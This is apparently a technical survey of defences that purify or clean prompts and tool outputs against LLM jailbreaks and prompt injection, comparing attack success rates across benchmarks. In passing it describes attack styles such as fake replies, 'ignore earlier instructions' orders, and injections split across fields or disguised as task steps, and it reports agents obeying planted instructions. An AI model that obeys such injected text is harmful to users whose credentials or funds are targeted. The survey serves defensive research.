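Li and colleagues developed the SecurityLingua defence for prompts that hide the request in a story or role-play. A small trained model estimates the probability that each word belongs to the user's real intention, and keeps the words that score above 0.5. For example, it might reduce a long detective story about a trader in forbidden goods to the words that make up the request for a plan to sell illegal goods online.

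The target then receives this short version in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. It also receives the original prompt unchanged. The target computes f(x, g(x)) instead of f(g(x)), which makes SecurityLingua a hybrid of purification and defensive prompting. If the compression is poor, the target still sees an honest user's original wording.

To train the compressor, Li and colleagues collected about 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, a little under half of them malicious. They had language models shorten long prompts and pad out short ones. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so they passed these to Mistral-Large and, in a few cases, to a Llama 2 model without safety training. A commercial model used as a purifier may also refuse, since it has to plainly restate harmful requests that it was trained to refuse.

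The compressor can only keep or delete words, so it cannot add an intention that the prompt does not contain. This probably also limits it when an attacker encodes the request or spreads it over many innocent-looking pieces, because the prompt may then contain no phrase that plainly states the request for the compressor to keep.

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 35% without a defence, 21% with the perplexity filter, 7% with SmoothLLM and 1% with SecurityLingua. These averages include six combinations of attack and target in which the undefended ASR was already 4% or less. In the other six, the averages were 69%, 42%, 14% and 2.5%, in the same order. The defences rank the same, but the ASRs are about twice as high.

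The defences differed most clearly on an attack that combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 70% with the perplexity filter, 56% with SmoothLLM and 3% with SecurityLingua. The filter may have done poorly because it averages perplexity over the whole prompt, so the long template dilutes the effect of the suffix. However, none of the attacks was designed to fool SecurityLingua's compressor.

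SecurityLingua added 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt on average, while SmoothLLM added about 4,260 tokens. GPT-4's average score on four ordinary tests was 69.7 without a defence, 72.0 with SecurityLingua and 58.0 with SmoothLLM. Most of SecurityLingua's gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.5%, and scores on the other three tests changed by a point or less.

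### Jailbreaks without gibberish

PAIR uses one language model to write a jailbreak, read the target's reply and revise the attempt. The result is ordinary prose, so there may be no improbable string to detect or delicate token sequence to break. Both Robey and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested defences against it:

| Target | Tested by | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | SecurityLingua |
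|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Robey and colleagues | 82% | 81% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Robey and colleagues | 76% | 15% | 12% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Li and colleagues | 71% | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Robey and colleagues | 50% | 43% | 25% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 34% | 30% | 19% | 2% |

In Robey and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter were almost equally effective against GCG, with average attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.75% and 0.5%. Both let through far more PAIR attacks. On Vicuna, the filter barely changed PAIR's ASR, and SmoothLLM still left it at 47%. A third defence, which deletes words missing from a dictionary, cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 58% to 10% but had no effect on PAIR's.

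GPT-3.5 is an exception, since the filter blocked most of the successful PAIR prompts in both tests. PAIR generates different prompts for different targets, and those that worked on GPT-3.5 were evidently less ordinary than those that worked on Vicuna, so "fluent" is only a rough label for this family of attacks.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) responds to this weakness by keeping SmoothLLM's vote but replacing the random character changes with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. These rewrites are meant to disrupt attacks written in prose while doing less damage to ordinary prompts. However, a rewrite that preserved all of the meaning would also preserve the fictional story or false justification that makes such an attack work.

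### A broader comparison

Hong and colleagues compared their nine defences on 100 harmful requests and 20 attacks. The five models they hosted themselves are all small, while the six they accessed through an API include recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. One of the six, DeepSeek-V3, also has downloadable parameters. For attacks that search for a prompt, they ran the search against the defended target.

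Two of the nine defences alter the prompt in ways close to those above. One is SmoothLLM. The other, back-translation, has a model reconstruct the prompt from the target's answer, in the hope that the reconstruction will state the request without the trick. The table gives their average ASRs and, in percentage points, the change on harmless tasks:

| Defence | Targets | ASR without → with defence | Multiple-choice accuracy | FollowBench | IFEval |
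|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | six through an interface | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| SmoothLLM | five run locally | 37.9% → 30.5% | +1.4 | −13.0 | −13.9 |
| Back-translation | six through an interface | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | −51.9 | −60.0 |
| Back-translation | five run locally | 37.9% → 10.3% | −58.7 | −47.6 | −39.2 |

FollowBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and both show losses from SmoothLLM that the multiple-choice questions largely miss.

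SmoothLLM's small effect does not contradict the near-zero ASRs in the original paper, because SmoothLLM counters attacks that use optimised gibberish, and these made up little of this test. GCG, which produces such gibberish, needs the target's parameters, so Hong and colleagues did not run it on the six models they accessed through an interface. The 16 attacks they ran on those models use disguises such as stories, persuasion, code and translation.

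Back-translation's low ASR is also less impressive than it looks. On the six models accessed through an interface, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2% to about 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because the reconstructed prompts left out the options. Refusals on the open-ended tasks rose by only 2.6 points, so the performance loss on those tasks came mainly from damaged prompts. Some harmful requests may have failed for the same reason.

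Hong and colleagues also measured how often defences backfire on harmful requests that contain no jailbreak, turning a safe answer into a harmful one. SmoothLLM did this for 11.3% of requests on the five locally run models, compared with 2.3% on the other six. Retokenization had a similar effect on Vicuna. On small models, SmoothLLM can therefore be worse than no defence against such requests.

The "perplexity_filter" in this comparison lowered the average ASR only from 37.7% to 34.9%. Unlike the filter that Jain and colleagues tested, it scores the target's possible answers instead of the incoming prompt, so its poor result does not mean that gibberish suffixes have become harder to detect.

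PrimeGuard, which assesses the risk of a request and routes it accordingly rather than purifying the prompt, had the best trade-off on the locally run models. It lowered the average ASR from 37.9% to 6.9%, while scores fell by 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 10 to 12 on the instruction-following tests. Hong and colleagues did not include SecurityLingua or plain paraphrasing, so it is unclear how either would do against this wider range of attacks.

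## Removing planted instructions from documents and tool outputs

To defend against prompt injections, the purifier processes each web page, email or database record that an agent's tools return before the target model reads it. For a user's task u and tool output x, the model receives g(u, x), or g(x) if the purifier is not given the task.

Four purifiers do this in different ways:

| Purifier | What goes in | What its model produces | What the agent reads |
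|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | tool output and user's task | a quotation of the injection | the original without the quoted passage |
| Sanitizer | tool output and user's task | a complete new version | the new version |
| DataFilter | user's task and one piece of text at a time | a copy without the injection | the copies, reassembled |
| CommandSans | tool output only | a label for each token | the tokens not labelled as instructions to an AI |

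### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary language model, without further training, to decide whether a tool output contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. A program then deletes the quoted passage from the tool output.

The model often gets spaces or punctuation slightly wrong when it quotes the injection, so an exact search for the quotation would fail. The program instead looks for the quoted words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This works even if the model leaves out a word, but not if it adds or changes one. As written, the rule can also delete too much. If the injection begins with "Please" and the same email contains an earlier "Please", the match starts at the earlier one and removes everything in between. Shi and colleagues measure how often the model misjudges whether a tool output contains an injection,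 which would not reveal failed matches or excess deletions.

They tested a GPT-4.1 agent on AgentDojo's 629 original cases, using four attack wordings and counting a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked. Without a defence, the ASR was 54.5%. It fell to 0.47% with GPT-4o as the purifier and to zero with GPT-4.1. In the GPT-4.1 test, the same model was both purifier and target. It followed more than half of the injections as an agent, but detected nearly all of them when prompted to look for them. The attacks were static and aimed at the agent, so they were not designed to mislead the purifier.

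Bhagwatkar and colleagues later copied PromptArmor's 0.47% figure into their comparison of defences for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was only the purifier in the original test, so the figure does not measure how well PromptArmor protects a GPT-4o agent.

The purifier's ability and its instructions both matter. GPT-3.5 could not explain the term "prompt injection", and it missed 60% of the contaminated tool outputs, which left an ASR of 34.5%. When Shi and colleagues added a definition to its instructions, it missed only 16% and the ASR fell to 6.8%. But it also flagged 11% of clean outputs, and utility under attack fell from 70% to 51%.

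The smallest open-weight Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean outputs. When allowed to reason before answering, it instead missed 76% of contaminated ones. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors with or without reasoning, so PromptArmor does not require a closed model.

### The Sanitizer and the Minimizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite each tool output from scratch. The prompt contains the user's task and the tool output, with instructions to remove any injected instruction to do something unrelated to that task, keep the original format, and retain personal or sensitive information, since the agent may need it. The model returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the original was safe, and the cleaned output, which is the only part the agent receives. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the same prompt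 for every benchmark and target.

They built a second program, the Minimizer, which edits what the agent sends to a tool. It reads the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's input to the tool, then removes from that input any information the tool does not need. A weather service, for instance, needs a city but not the user's home address. The agent has already read the injection by the time the Minimizer runs, so the Minimizer can limit what an attacker steals but cannot stop the agent from being misled.

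Bhagwatkar and colleagues report these results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer works better without the Minimizer, because it already stops every attack and the Minimizer only removes information that some tasks need. The rise in utility under attack is plausible, because an agent that never receives the injection can continue with the user's task.

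The Sanitizer's utility loss without attacks is less certain. In the same paper's detailed results, its benign utility is 67.7%, which makes the loss 15 points instead of 9, and the undefended ASR is 34.2% instead of 57.7%. The two sets of results use different attack wordings, but this cannot explain the difference in benign utility, which is measured without attacks. It probably does not explain the gap in ASR either, since Wang and colleagues, who developed DataFilter, found that the same two wordings succeeded almost equally often against GPT-4o. The Sanitizer's own ASR is about zero in both sets.

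On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer lowered the ASR from 68.8% to 16.3% and benign utility from 72.8% to 64.3%. (The undefended ASR and the undefended utility under attack are both printed as 68.75 ± 1.00, so one may be a copying error.) This benchmark forces the attacker's tools on the agent, so some of the remaining 16.3% may not come from text that the Sanitizer missed.

On tau-bench, the Sanitizer reduced the ASR from 56.1% to zero, and utility rose. Without attacks, the agent completed 59.1% of the tasks with the Sanitizer and 51.7% without it. Under attack, it completed 63.9% with the Sanitizer and 47.4% without it. The gain without attacks is surprising because a purifier adds no information, though perhaps the rewritten tool outputs were easier to read. But the agent with the Sanitizer also did better under attack than without one, and an attack should not make tasks easier. Differences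 of several points can therefore arise without the purifier causing them, even though the reported margins are only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The results are weak evidence that the Sanitizer helped utility on tau-bench, though they are good evidence that it did no serious harm.

The Sanitizer does not seem to depend on one particular model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B as the Sanitizer, with GPT-4o as the agent, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed close to zero.

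### DataFilter

Wang and colleagues trained a purifier specifically for this job. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to copy the benign part of a text and leave out any injection. Training minimises the loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x)

Here θ stands for the purifier's parameters, u for the user's task, x for the incoming text and x_clean for the correct output. The loss is low when the purifier assigns a high probability to each token of x_clean.

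The training data come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about 19,000 of which come with a text to work on. To simulate an attack, Wang and colleagues take one instruction u with its text x_a and insert another instruction u′ with its text x′. Each training example is a triple:

- **Task:** u
- **Input:** x = x_a + u′ + x′
- **Correct output:** x_clean = x_a

The injection goes at the start of the text in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random point in the other 60%. Each Alpaca sample appears once without an injection and once with each of three attack styles: a plain instruction, an order to disregard earlier instructions, and a fake reply that makes the user's task look finished. This gives about 76,000 examples. According to the paper's settings, training ran for 300 steps of 32 examples each, so it used only about an eighth of them.

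Early versions had two faults typical of text-generating models. After leaving out an injection, the model sometimes invented a continuation of the benign text. Wang and colleagues therefore shortened the benign text in 20% of the attacked examples and removed it entirely in another 15%, which taught the model to stop where the benign text ends. Some outputs also repeated endlessly, so the researchers added a special marker for the end of the cleaned text.

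The filter needs the user's task to separate text it should keep from text it should remove. A version trained without the task had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo, but only by discarding everything that looked like an instruction, including legitimate ones. However, the injections in the training data come from randomly chosen other tasks, so the filter mostly learns to remove text that does not fit the user's request. An injection that looks like a step in the user's task is harder to recognise, and Wang and colleagues saw such injections succeed when an attacker optimised against the filter.

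Many tools return JSON, a format of named and often nested fields. When DataFilter cleaned a whole JSON text at once, the result was sometimes invalid. A program now separates the fields, has the model filter each name and each value, and reassembles the structure. This protects the format, but because the model never processes two fields together, an instruction split between an email's subject and body might look harmless in both places.

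DataFilter also works poorly when the user's message is very long. In InjecAgent, this message includes tool descriptions and policies as well as the question, so Wang and colleagues gave the filter only the question. Developers would have to do the same in their own applications.

The results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo cover four attack wordings. Wang and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, with GPT-4.1 as its purifier:

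| Attack wording | No defence | PromptArmor, reimplemented | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Message presented as important | 42.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| The same, with details such as the user's name | 42.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

DataFilter's highest ASR was 1.2% and the highest without a defence was 42.5%, but these figures come from different attacks. The 1.2% is for the plain instruction, which succeeded 3.1% of the time without a defence. DataFilter stopped about three fifths of the successful plain attacks and nearly all of the others. A plain instruction has no telltale phrase, so it may be harder to distinguish from ordinary text.

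PromptArmor's code was not available, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version. In their first attempts, the model sometimes described where the injection was as well as quoting it, and the extra words disrupted the matching. They changed the prompt to prevent this. The prompt they print omits the user's task, which Shi and colleagues say can help the model spot an injection, so this version may be weaker than the original. In any case, the average ASRs on AgentDojo, 0.4% for DataFilter and 0.7% for PromptArmor, are too close to rank the two.

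Wang and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.2% for DataFilter and 5.9% for PromptArmor across three benchmarks, using the most successful attack on each. Most of this gap comes from InjecAgent, where the highest ASR was 2.0% for DataFilter and 11.2% for PromptArmor. On SEP, it was 3.4% for DataFilter and 4.0% for PromptArmor. InjecAgent does not measure utility, so its results cannot show whether DataFilter stopped more attacks there only by deleting more text.

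### CommandSans and SONAR

DataFilter and the Sanitizer use the user's task to determine what belongs in a text. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) instead removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether malicious or not, and keeps instructions to people. In the paper's example, an email lists steps for its human recipient and then adds a note to the recipient's AI assistant. CommandSans should delete only the note.

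The purifier is a 279-million-parameter classifier that labels each token as part of such an instruction or not. Das and colleagues chose a model that cannot generate text or follow instructions so that an injection could not hijack the purifier itself. To train it, they had GPT-4 label 4,000 texts from existing collections of instructions and tool calls, none of which contained planted attacks. An extended version adds 5,431 artificial tool outputs with injections, as well as random characters and formatting tags to make the training texts messier.

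For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34.7% to 5.8% with the basic version and 3.5% with the extended one. Das and colleagues also trained a similar classifier to recognise malicious injections rather than instructions addressed to an AI. With that classifier, the ASR was 21.9%. Its training data also differed, but the large gap suggests that checking whether text is addressed to an AI helps detect injections.

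The extended version did worse than the basic version on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables, news articles and questions about code. The basic version lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 57.1% to 13.8%, but the extended version lowered it only to 26.5%. On tables, the ASR was 11% with the basic version and 45% with the extended version. The classifier may have overfitted to the kind of artificial injections it was trained on.

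Neither version helped much with questions about code, where the ASR fell from 35.5% without a defence to 33% at best. Das and colleagues found that in these cases CommandSans had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

Das and colleagues also estimate an attack success rate of zero for the extended version on Agent Security Bench. This cannot be compared with the Sanitizer's 16.3%, because they counted an attack as successful if the purifier failed to remove the injection properly, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted calls to the attacker's tools, which can happen even after the injection is gone.

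*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, which also avoids using a generative model. It uses a model that scores whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. SONAR scores a document's sentences against the user's request and against each other, then deletes those that conflict most with the request. It also deletes closely related sentences, because an injection often runs over several sentences, some of which look harmless on their own. Datta and colleagues report ASRs near zero and better results than nine other defences. Like DataFilter, SONAR depends on the injection being out of place in the user's task.

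### The AgentDojo results side by side

All four purifiers have results for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo under the wording that presents the injection as an important message. Each cell gives the figure without and then with the purifier:

| Purifier | Who tested it | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | DataFilter's developers | 42.2% → 2.5% | 81.4% → 72.2% | 46.7% → 67.1% |
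| Sanitizer | its own developers | 57.7% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
| DataFilter | its own developers | 42.2% → 0.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% | 46.7% → 72.5% |
| CommandSans, basic | its own developers | 34.7% → 5.8% | 69.1% → 74.2% | 46.9% → 63.0% |
| CommandSans, extended | its own developers | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% | 46.9% → 63.8% |

Every purifier stopped most of the attacks and raised utility under attack by at least 16 points, and these effects are too large to be noise.

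The table is much less useful for ranking the purifiers. The undefended agents should be nearly identical, but their ASRs range from 34.7% to 57.7% and their benign utility from 69.1% to 83.0%. "GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model, and Wang and colleagues found that even a single version gave varying results at its least random setting. The overall figures may also combine the four environments differently. Das and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 629 cases, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 949.

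Chance can substantially affect the benign utility figures. DataFilter reduced the number of tasks solved by two out of 97, and PromptArmor by nine. With CommandSans, the agent solved five more tasks, or eight more with the extended version. Deleting text from clean tool outputs should not help an agent solve tasks, so most of this gain is probably noise. If so, DataFilter's loss of two tasks is only weak evidence that it harms utility.

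PromptArmor's loss of nine tasks is harder to dismiss, and Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes removed harmless content. But in Shi and colleagues' own test, GPT-4.1 flagged only 0.56% of clean tool outputs, which would rarely disrupt a task. The changed prompt may have made the model flag more harmless content. Comparisons with rival defences often have this kind of problem, because developers have usually spent longer adjusting their own.

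### PISanitizer and long documents

AgentDojo's tool outputs are fairly short. An injection of one or two sentences is much harder to find in a 10,000-word report. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small model the document, tells it to follow any instructions in the text, and then looks at which words influenced it.

The method uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. PISanitizer has Llama 3.1 8B generate a single token and gives each token k in the document a score:

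s_k = max over layers l of (1/H) × Σ_h a_k(l, h)

Here a_k(l, h) is the weight that the new token gives to token k in attention head h of layer l, and H is the number of heads per layer. Averaging over all layers as well would weaken the signal, because many layers carry little information about instructions. PISanitizer then smooths the scores, groups neighbouring peaks and deletes the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections.

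The idea is that an instruction a model readily obeys should also attract more attention and be easier to find, so an attacker would struggle to write one that is both effective and hard to detect. PISanitizer needs access to the small model's internals, but the target can be a closed model.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six kinds of long-document task, with 100 examples of each. Most of the attacks failed on GPT-4o even without a defence. The ASR was 50% on code completion and between 0% and 22% on the other five tasks. PISanitizer reduced it to at most 1% on all six. On the code task, the similarity between GPT-4o's answer and the correct one fell from 0.76 to 0.38 under attack, and PISanitizer restored it to 0.74.

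The PISanitizer paper compared its method with rival purifiers, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target. DataFilter's attack success rate (ASR) was between 0% and 30%, depending on the task. PromptArmor, which had to be reimplemented here too, used GPT-4o as its purifier and had an ASR between 24% and 75%. PISanitizer's ASR was at most 1%.

PromptArmor performs far worse here than on AgentDojo, but document length may not be the only reason. The injections in this comparison told the model to give a particular false answer to the user's question, so they were on the same subject as the task. AgentDojo's attackers mostly want something unrelated, such as a payment to a stranger. A fairer test of length would put the same injection into short and long versions of the same document.

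### CausalArmor

The purifiers described so far process every tool output, although most outputs contain no attack. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) runs only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message or changing a file. It then measures whether the user's request or some outside text is the main reason for the action.

For a proposed action Y and a part X of everything the agent has read, C, the influence of X is:

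Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

In other words, they remove X and see how much less likely the action becomes. They divide the result by the number of tokens in Y so that long and short actions are comparable. CausalArmor flags an outside text S if:

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

Here U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At the default of τ = 0, a text is flagged only if it has more influence than the request. With a higher τ, more texts are cleaned. Closed models often do not expose the necessary probabilities, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B.

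If CausalArmor flags a text, another model rewrites it using the user's request and the action the agent was about to take. The agent may already have written down reasons for obeying the injection, so CausalArmor also replaces that reasoning with a neutral placeholder. The agent then decides again. Averaged over all the models and attacks in Kim and colleagues' tests, the ASR was 0.29% with the placeholder step and 1.75% without it, so cleaning the text alone is not always enough once the agent has read the original. These tests used Gemini and Claude models as agents, so the results are not comparable with those for GPT-4o.

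Selective cleaning also has weaknesses. If a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email, the email will rightly influence the agent more than the user's short message does. CausalArmor would probably flag the email, and the outcome would depend on how well the rewriting model understood the task. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker might spread an injection over several texts so that none of them stands out.

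### Regenerating or deleting

The Sanitizer and DataFilter regenerate the whole text, while PromptArmor, CommandSans, SONAR and PISanitizer cut pieces out of the original. Deletion preserves exact details better because it leaves the remaining text unchanged. A model that regenerates an invoice can miscopy a digit of the account number even when there is no attack.

The difference also matters if an injection hijacks the purifier. A hijacked purifier that can only delete text may leave the attack in place or remove something useful, but it cannot write new sentences. One that regenerates the text can pass anything to the agent, including a new instruction that serves the attacker.

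Regenerating a document is more error-prone when the document is long. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, the target had to find which of 30 encyclopedia paragraphs matched a summary. Without attacks, it always succeeded with no purifier, with PISanitizer and with PromptArmor, but it succeeded only 33% of the time with DataFilter, which regenerates the text. Deletion can also cause failures. PromptLocate, which divides a text into segments and removes the suspicious ones, removed so much clean text that the target succeeded only 27% of the time.

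An advantage of regeneration is that the model does not have to mark exactly where an injection begins and ends. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that injections disguised as harmless background information got past PromptArmor much more often than they got past the Sanitizer. They attribute this to the Sanitizer's rewriting and its explanation of each removal. But the two purifiers also use different prompts, so the test does not show how much regeneration contributed. A better comparison would give one model the same document twice with otherwise identical instructions, asking once for a clean copy and once for a list of passages to delete.

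## How the target model changes the result

An attack success rate measures two models together. The purifier determines whether a planted instruction gets through, and the target determines whether anything comes of it. If an injection cannot succeed once the purifier has removed it, then:

ASR = s × o

If the purifier runs separately from the target and receives the same texts, the share of injections that survive purification (s) should be the same for every target. Any difference in attack success rate (ASR) then comes from the share of surviving injections that the target obeys (o).

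Papers rarely report either factor, but the undefended ASR, a, gives a rough idea of o. If the target obeys surviving injections about as often as it obeys injections in general, then o ≈ a, and:

s ≈ (ASR with the purifier) ÷ a

Reduction in percentage points ≈ a × (1 − s)

Relative reduction ≈ 1 − s

On this assumption the reduction in points depends on the target, while the relative reduction depends only on the purifier.

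Wang and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which deletes whatever a language model quotes as an injection, with two targets on the SEP benchmark, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns estimate s by dividing the ASR with the purifier by the ASR without it:

| Attack wording | GPT-4o, without → with | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with | s from GPT-4o | s from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
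| Plain instruction | 14.1% → 4.0% | 71.4% → 21.9% | 28% | 31% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 11.1% → 1.7% | 69.3% → 2.1% | 15% | 3% |
| Fake reply | 11.5% → 4.0% | 95.0% → 44.1% | 35% | 46% |
| Fake reply and order to ignore | 13.0% → 3.2% | 91.7% → 7.0% | 25% | 8% |
| Fake conversation of several turns | 4.9% → 3.6% | 89.8% → 58.5% | 73% | 65% |
| Reference to the user's task | 35.9% → 1.6% | 82.2% → 1.7% | 4% | 2% |

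Under the fake-reply attack, the ASR with PromptArmor was 4.0% on GPT-4o and 44.1% on Llama. PromptArmor probably did about equally well in both tests, letting through a third to a half of the injections, most of which then failed on GPT-4o. The target model has a larger effect under the fake-conversation attack. That attack succeeded on GPT-4o only 4.9% of the time with no purifier, so an ASR of 3.6% with PromptArmor looks like good protection even though roughly two thirds of the injections got through.

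A target that readily follows injected instructions is better for testing a purifier. Llama follows 95% of fake replies, so its ASR with a purifier is close to the share of injections that survive the purifier. PromptArmor and DataFilter have similar highest ASRs on GPT-4o (4.0% and 3.4%), but on Llama their highest ASRs are 58.5% and 4.6%.

With PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4.1 as its purifier, estimated survival on Llama fell from 46% to 8% when the fake reply came with an order to ignore earlier instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 detects familiar attack styles, and this order is probably the most familiar.

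The two estimates of s disagree in some rows, most clearly for the plain order to ignore. GPT-4o's 1.7% on that attack is only 17 successes in 1,000 cases. SEP counts any answer that contains a telltale word as a success, so a few accidental matches would distort the ratio. The injections that survive the purifier may also be more or less persuasive than those it catches, in which case o differs from a.

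### The same purifier on other benchmarks

On InjecAgent, DataFilter left almost the same ASR on both targets. It cut the ASR of plain attacks from 34.4% to 2.0% on GPT-4o and from 23.1% to 2.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. When few injections survive filtering, how readily the target follows them has little effect on ASR.

GPT-4o was the more vulnerable of the two models on InjecAgent, although it had been far more resistant on SEP. The likely reason is that an InjecAgent attack succeeds only if the agent makes a working tool call, which a small model may fail to do even when it tries to obey the injected instruction. A model's measured obedience therefore depends on the benchmark, and a tester cannot assume that a figure from one benchmark holds on another.

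PromptArmor's results for the plain attacks fit the identity well. It left an ASR of 11.2% on GPT-4o and 7.8% on Llama, about a third of the undefended figure in both cases. Its results for the emphatic version do not fit, because the undefended rates were nearly equal (38.6% on GPT-4o and 37.8% on Llama) but PromptArmor left 10.0% on GPT-4o and 1.0% on Llama. GPT-4.1 can give different answers to the same text, but a tenfold gap over about a thousand cases is too large for ordinary randomness, and its cause is unclear.

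Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their Sanitizer with one closed target and three open-weight ones:

| Target | InjecAgent ASR, plain attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 0.3% | 34.2% → 0.01% | 60.9% → 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% → 3.0% | 36.3% → 0.15% | 47.3% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8% → 0.5% | 38.4% → 0.03% | 35.7% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1% → 0.3% | 21.0% → 0.59% | 25.9% → 33.5% |

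On InjecAgent, the Sanitizer lowered Llama's ASR by 66 points and GPT-4o's by 8. On AgentDojo, it lowered both by about 35. The InjecAgent reductions differ so much in points because GPT-4o's ASR was already low without the Sanitizer. In relative terms, the reduction was about 96% for both models, so the InjecAgent gap doesn't show that the Sanitizer suits Llama better.

The effect on utility varies more. An agent should complete more of the user's tasks when attacks are blocked, and three of the four did. Llama did slightly worse, mainly because its utility in the Slack environment fell from 53.0% to 31.4%, while Qwen3 32B's rose there from 44.4% to 56.8%. If Llama also sanitized the messages in its own runs, it may have damaged them. In that case, the two rows compare different purifiers as well as different targets.

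These AgentDojo figures come from the original version of the benchmark. In the repaired version, Qwen3 32B's office results match GPT-4o's exactly, including the margins of error, both without a defence and with each of the paper's own defences. Two models would not match this exactly by chance, so someone probably copied one model's figures into the other's rows.

### INFUSE's test of rewriting

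Nguyen and colleagues used INFUSE to compare many more targets. In INFUSE, an agent can run any shell command inside an isolated container. There are 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files, and 56 attacks, whose aims include stealing credentials, granting extra privileges and installing malicious packages. The attacker's text may be in a file, a file name, a configuration setting, an archive or a program's output, and each attack runs only on tasks that have a suitable place for its text. The 19 models produced 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no defence. The mean ASR without a defence was 19.6%.

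Nguyen and colleagues ran their main comparison of defences on only five models, with 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. They picked tasks on which attacks often succeeded, because a defence's benefit can be measured only on such tasks. This raised the undefended ASR to 58.2%, so the reductions in percentage points are larger than they would be on the whole benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Mean ASR |
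|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions | tells the agent to follow only the user's task, and repeats this after every tool output | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | label outside text by its source | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | the agent's own model restates outside text neutrally | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | blocks text that it classifies as malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | blocks text that it classifies as malicious | 44.0% |

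Rewriting, the only purifier among the five defences, lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) by 16.3 points. Hardened instructions lowered it by 43.9, and the two guards did only slightly worse than rewriting. With rewriting, the ASR rose by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. If the mean gives the five models equal weight, the ASR on the other three must have fallen by about 30 points on average.

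The two increases may come from a difference in the tasks tested. For both models, the undefended runs cover ten tasks, but the rewriting runs cover only seven of them. Across all 19 models, the undefended ASR averages 43% on those seven tasks, but only 15% and 25% on two of the three missing ones. On these averages, including those two tasks would lower a baseline by about five points, which is enough to account for both increases. A comparison on the same seven tasks might show that rewriting made no difference on these models, or that it helped slightly.

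Rewriting performed poorly, perhaps because the rewriter had to remove commands but keep code, file paths and structured data unchanged. In a command-line environment, an attacker can hide a lot in those. The rewriter also did not see the user's task, which the Sanitizer and DataFilter both use to decide what is out of place. A neutral restatement may even help the attacker by making an order look like a project requirement. GPT-5, which was not among the five models, often carried out injections because it took them for prerequisites of the user's task.

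Each agent's own model did the rewriting, so s and o both changed with the target. Nguyen and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid mixing two models in one system, but we can't tell from their results whether the model rewrote inputs poorly or the agent was too ready to follow any injections that remained. A model that easily follows injections may also follow them while rewriting. The weak result is therefore fair evidence against asking a vulnerable model to clean its own inputs, but it tells us much less about DataFilter or a Sanitizer that runs on a stronger model.

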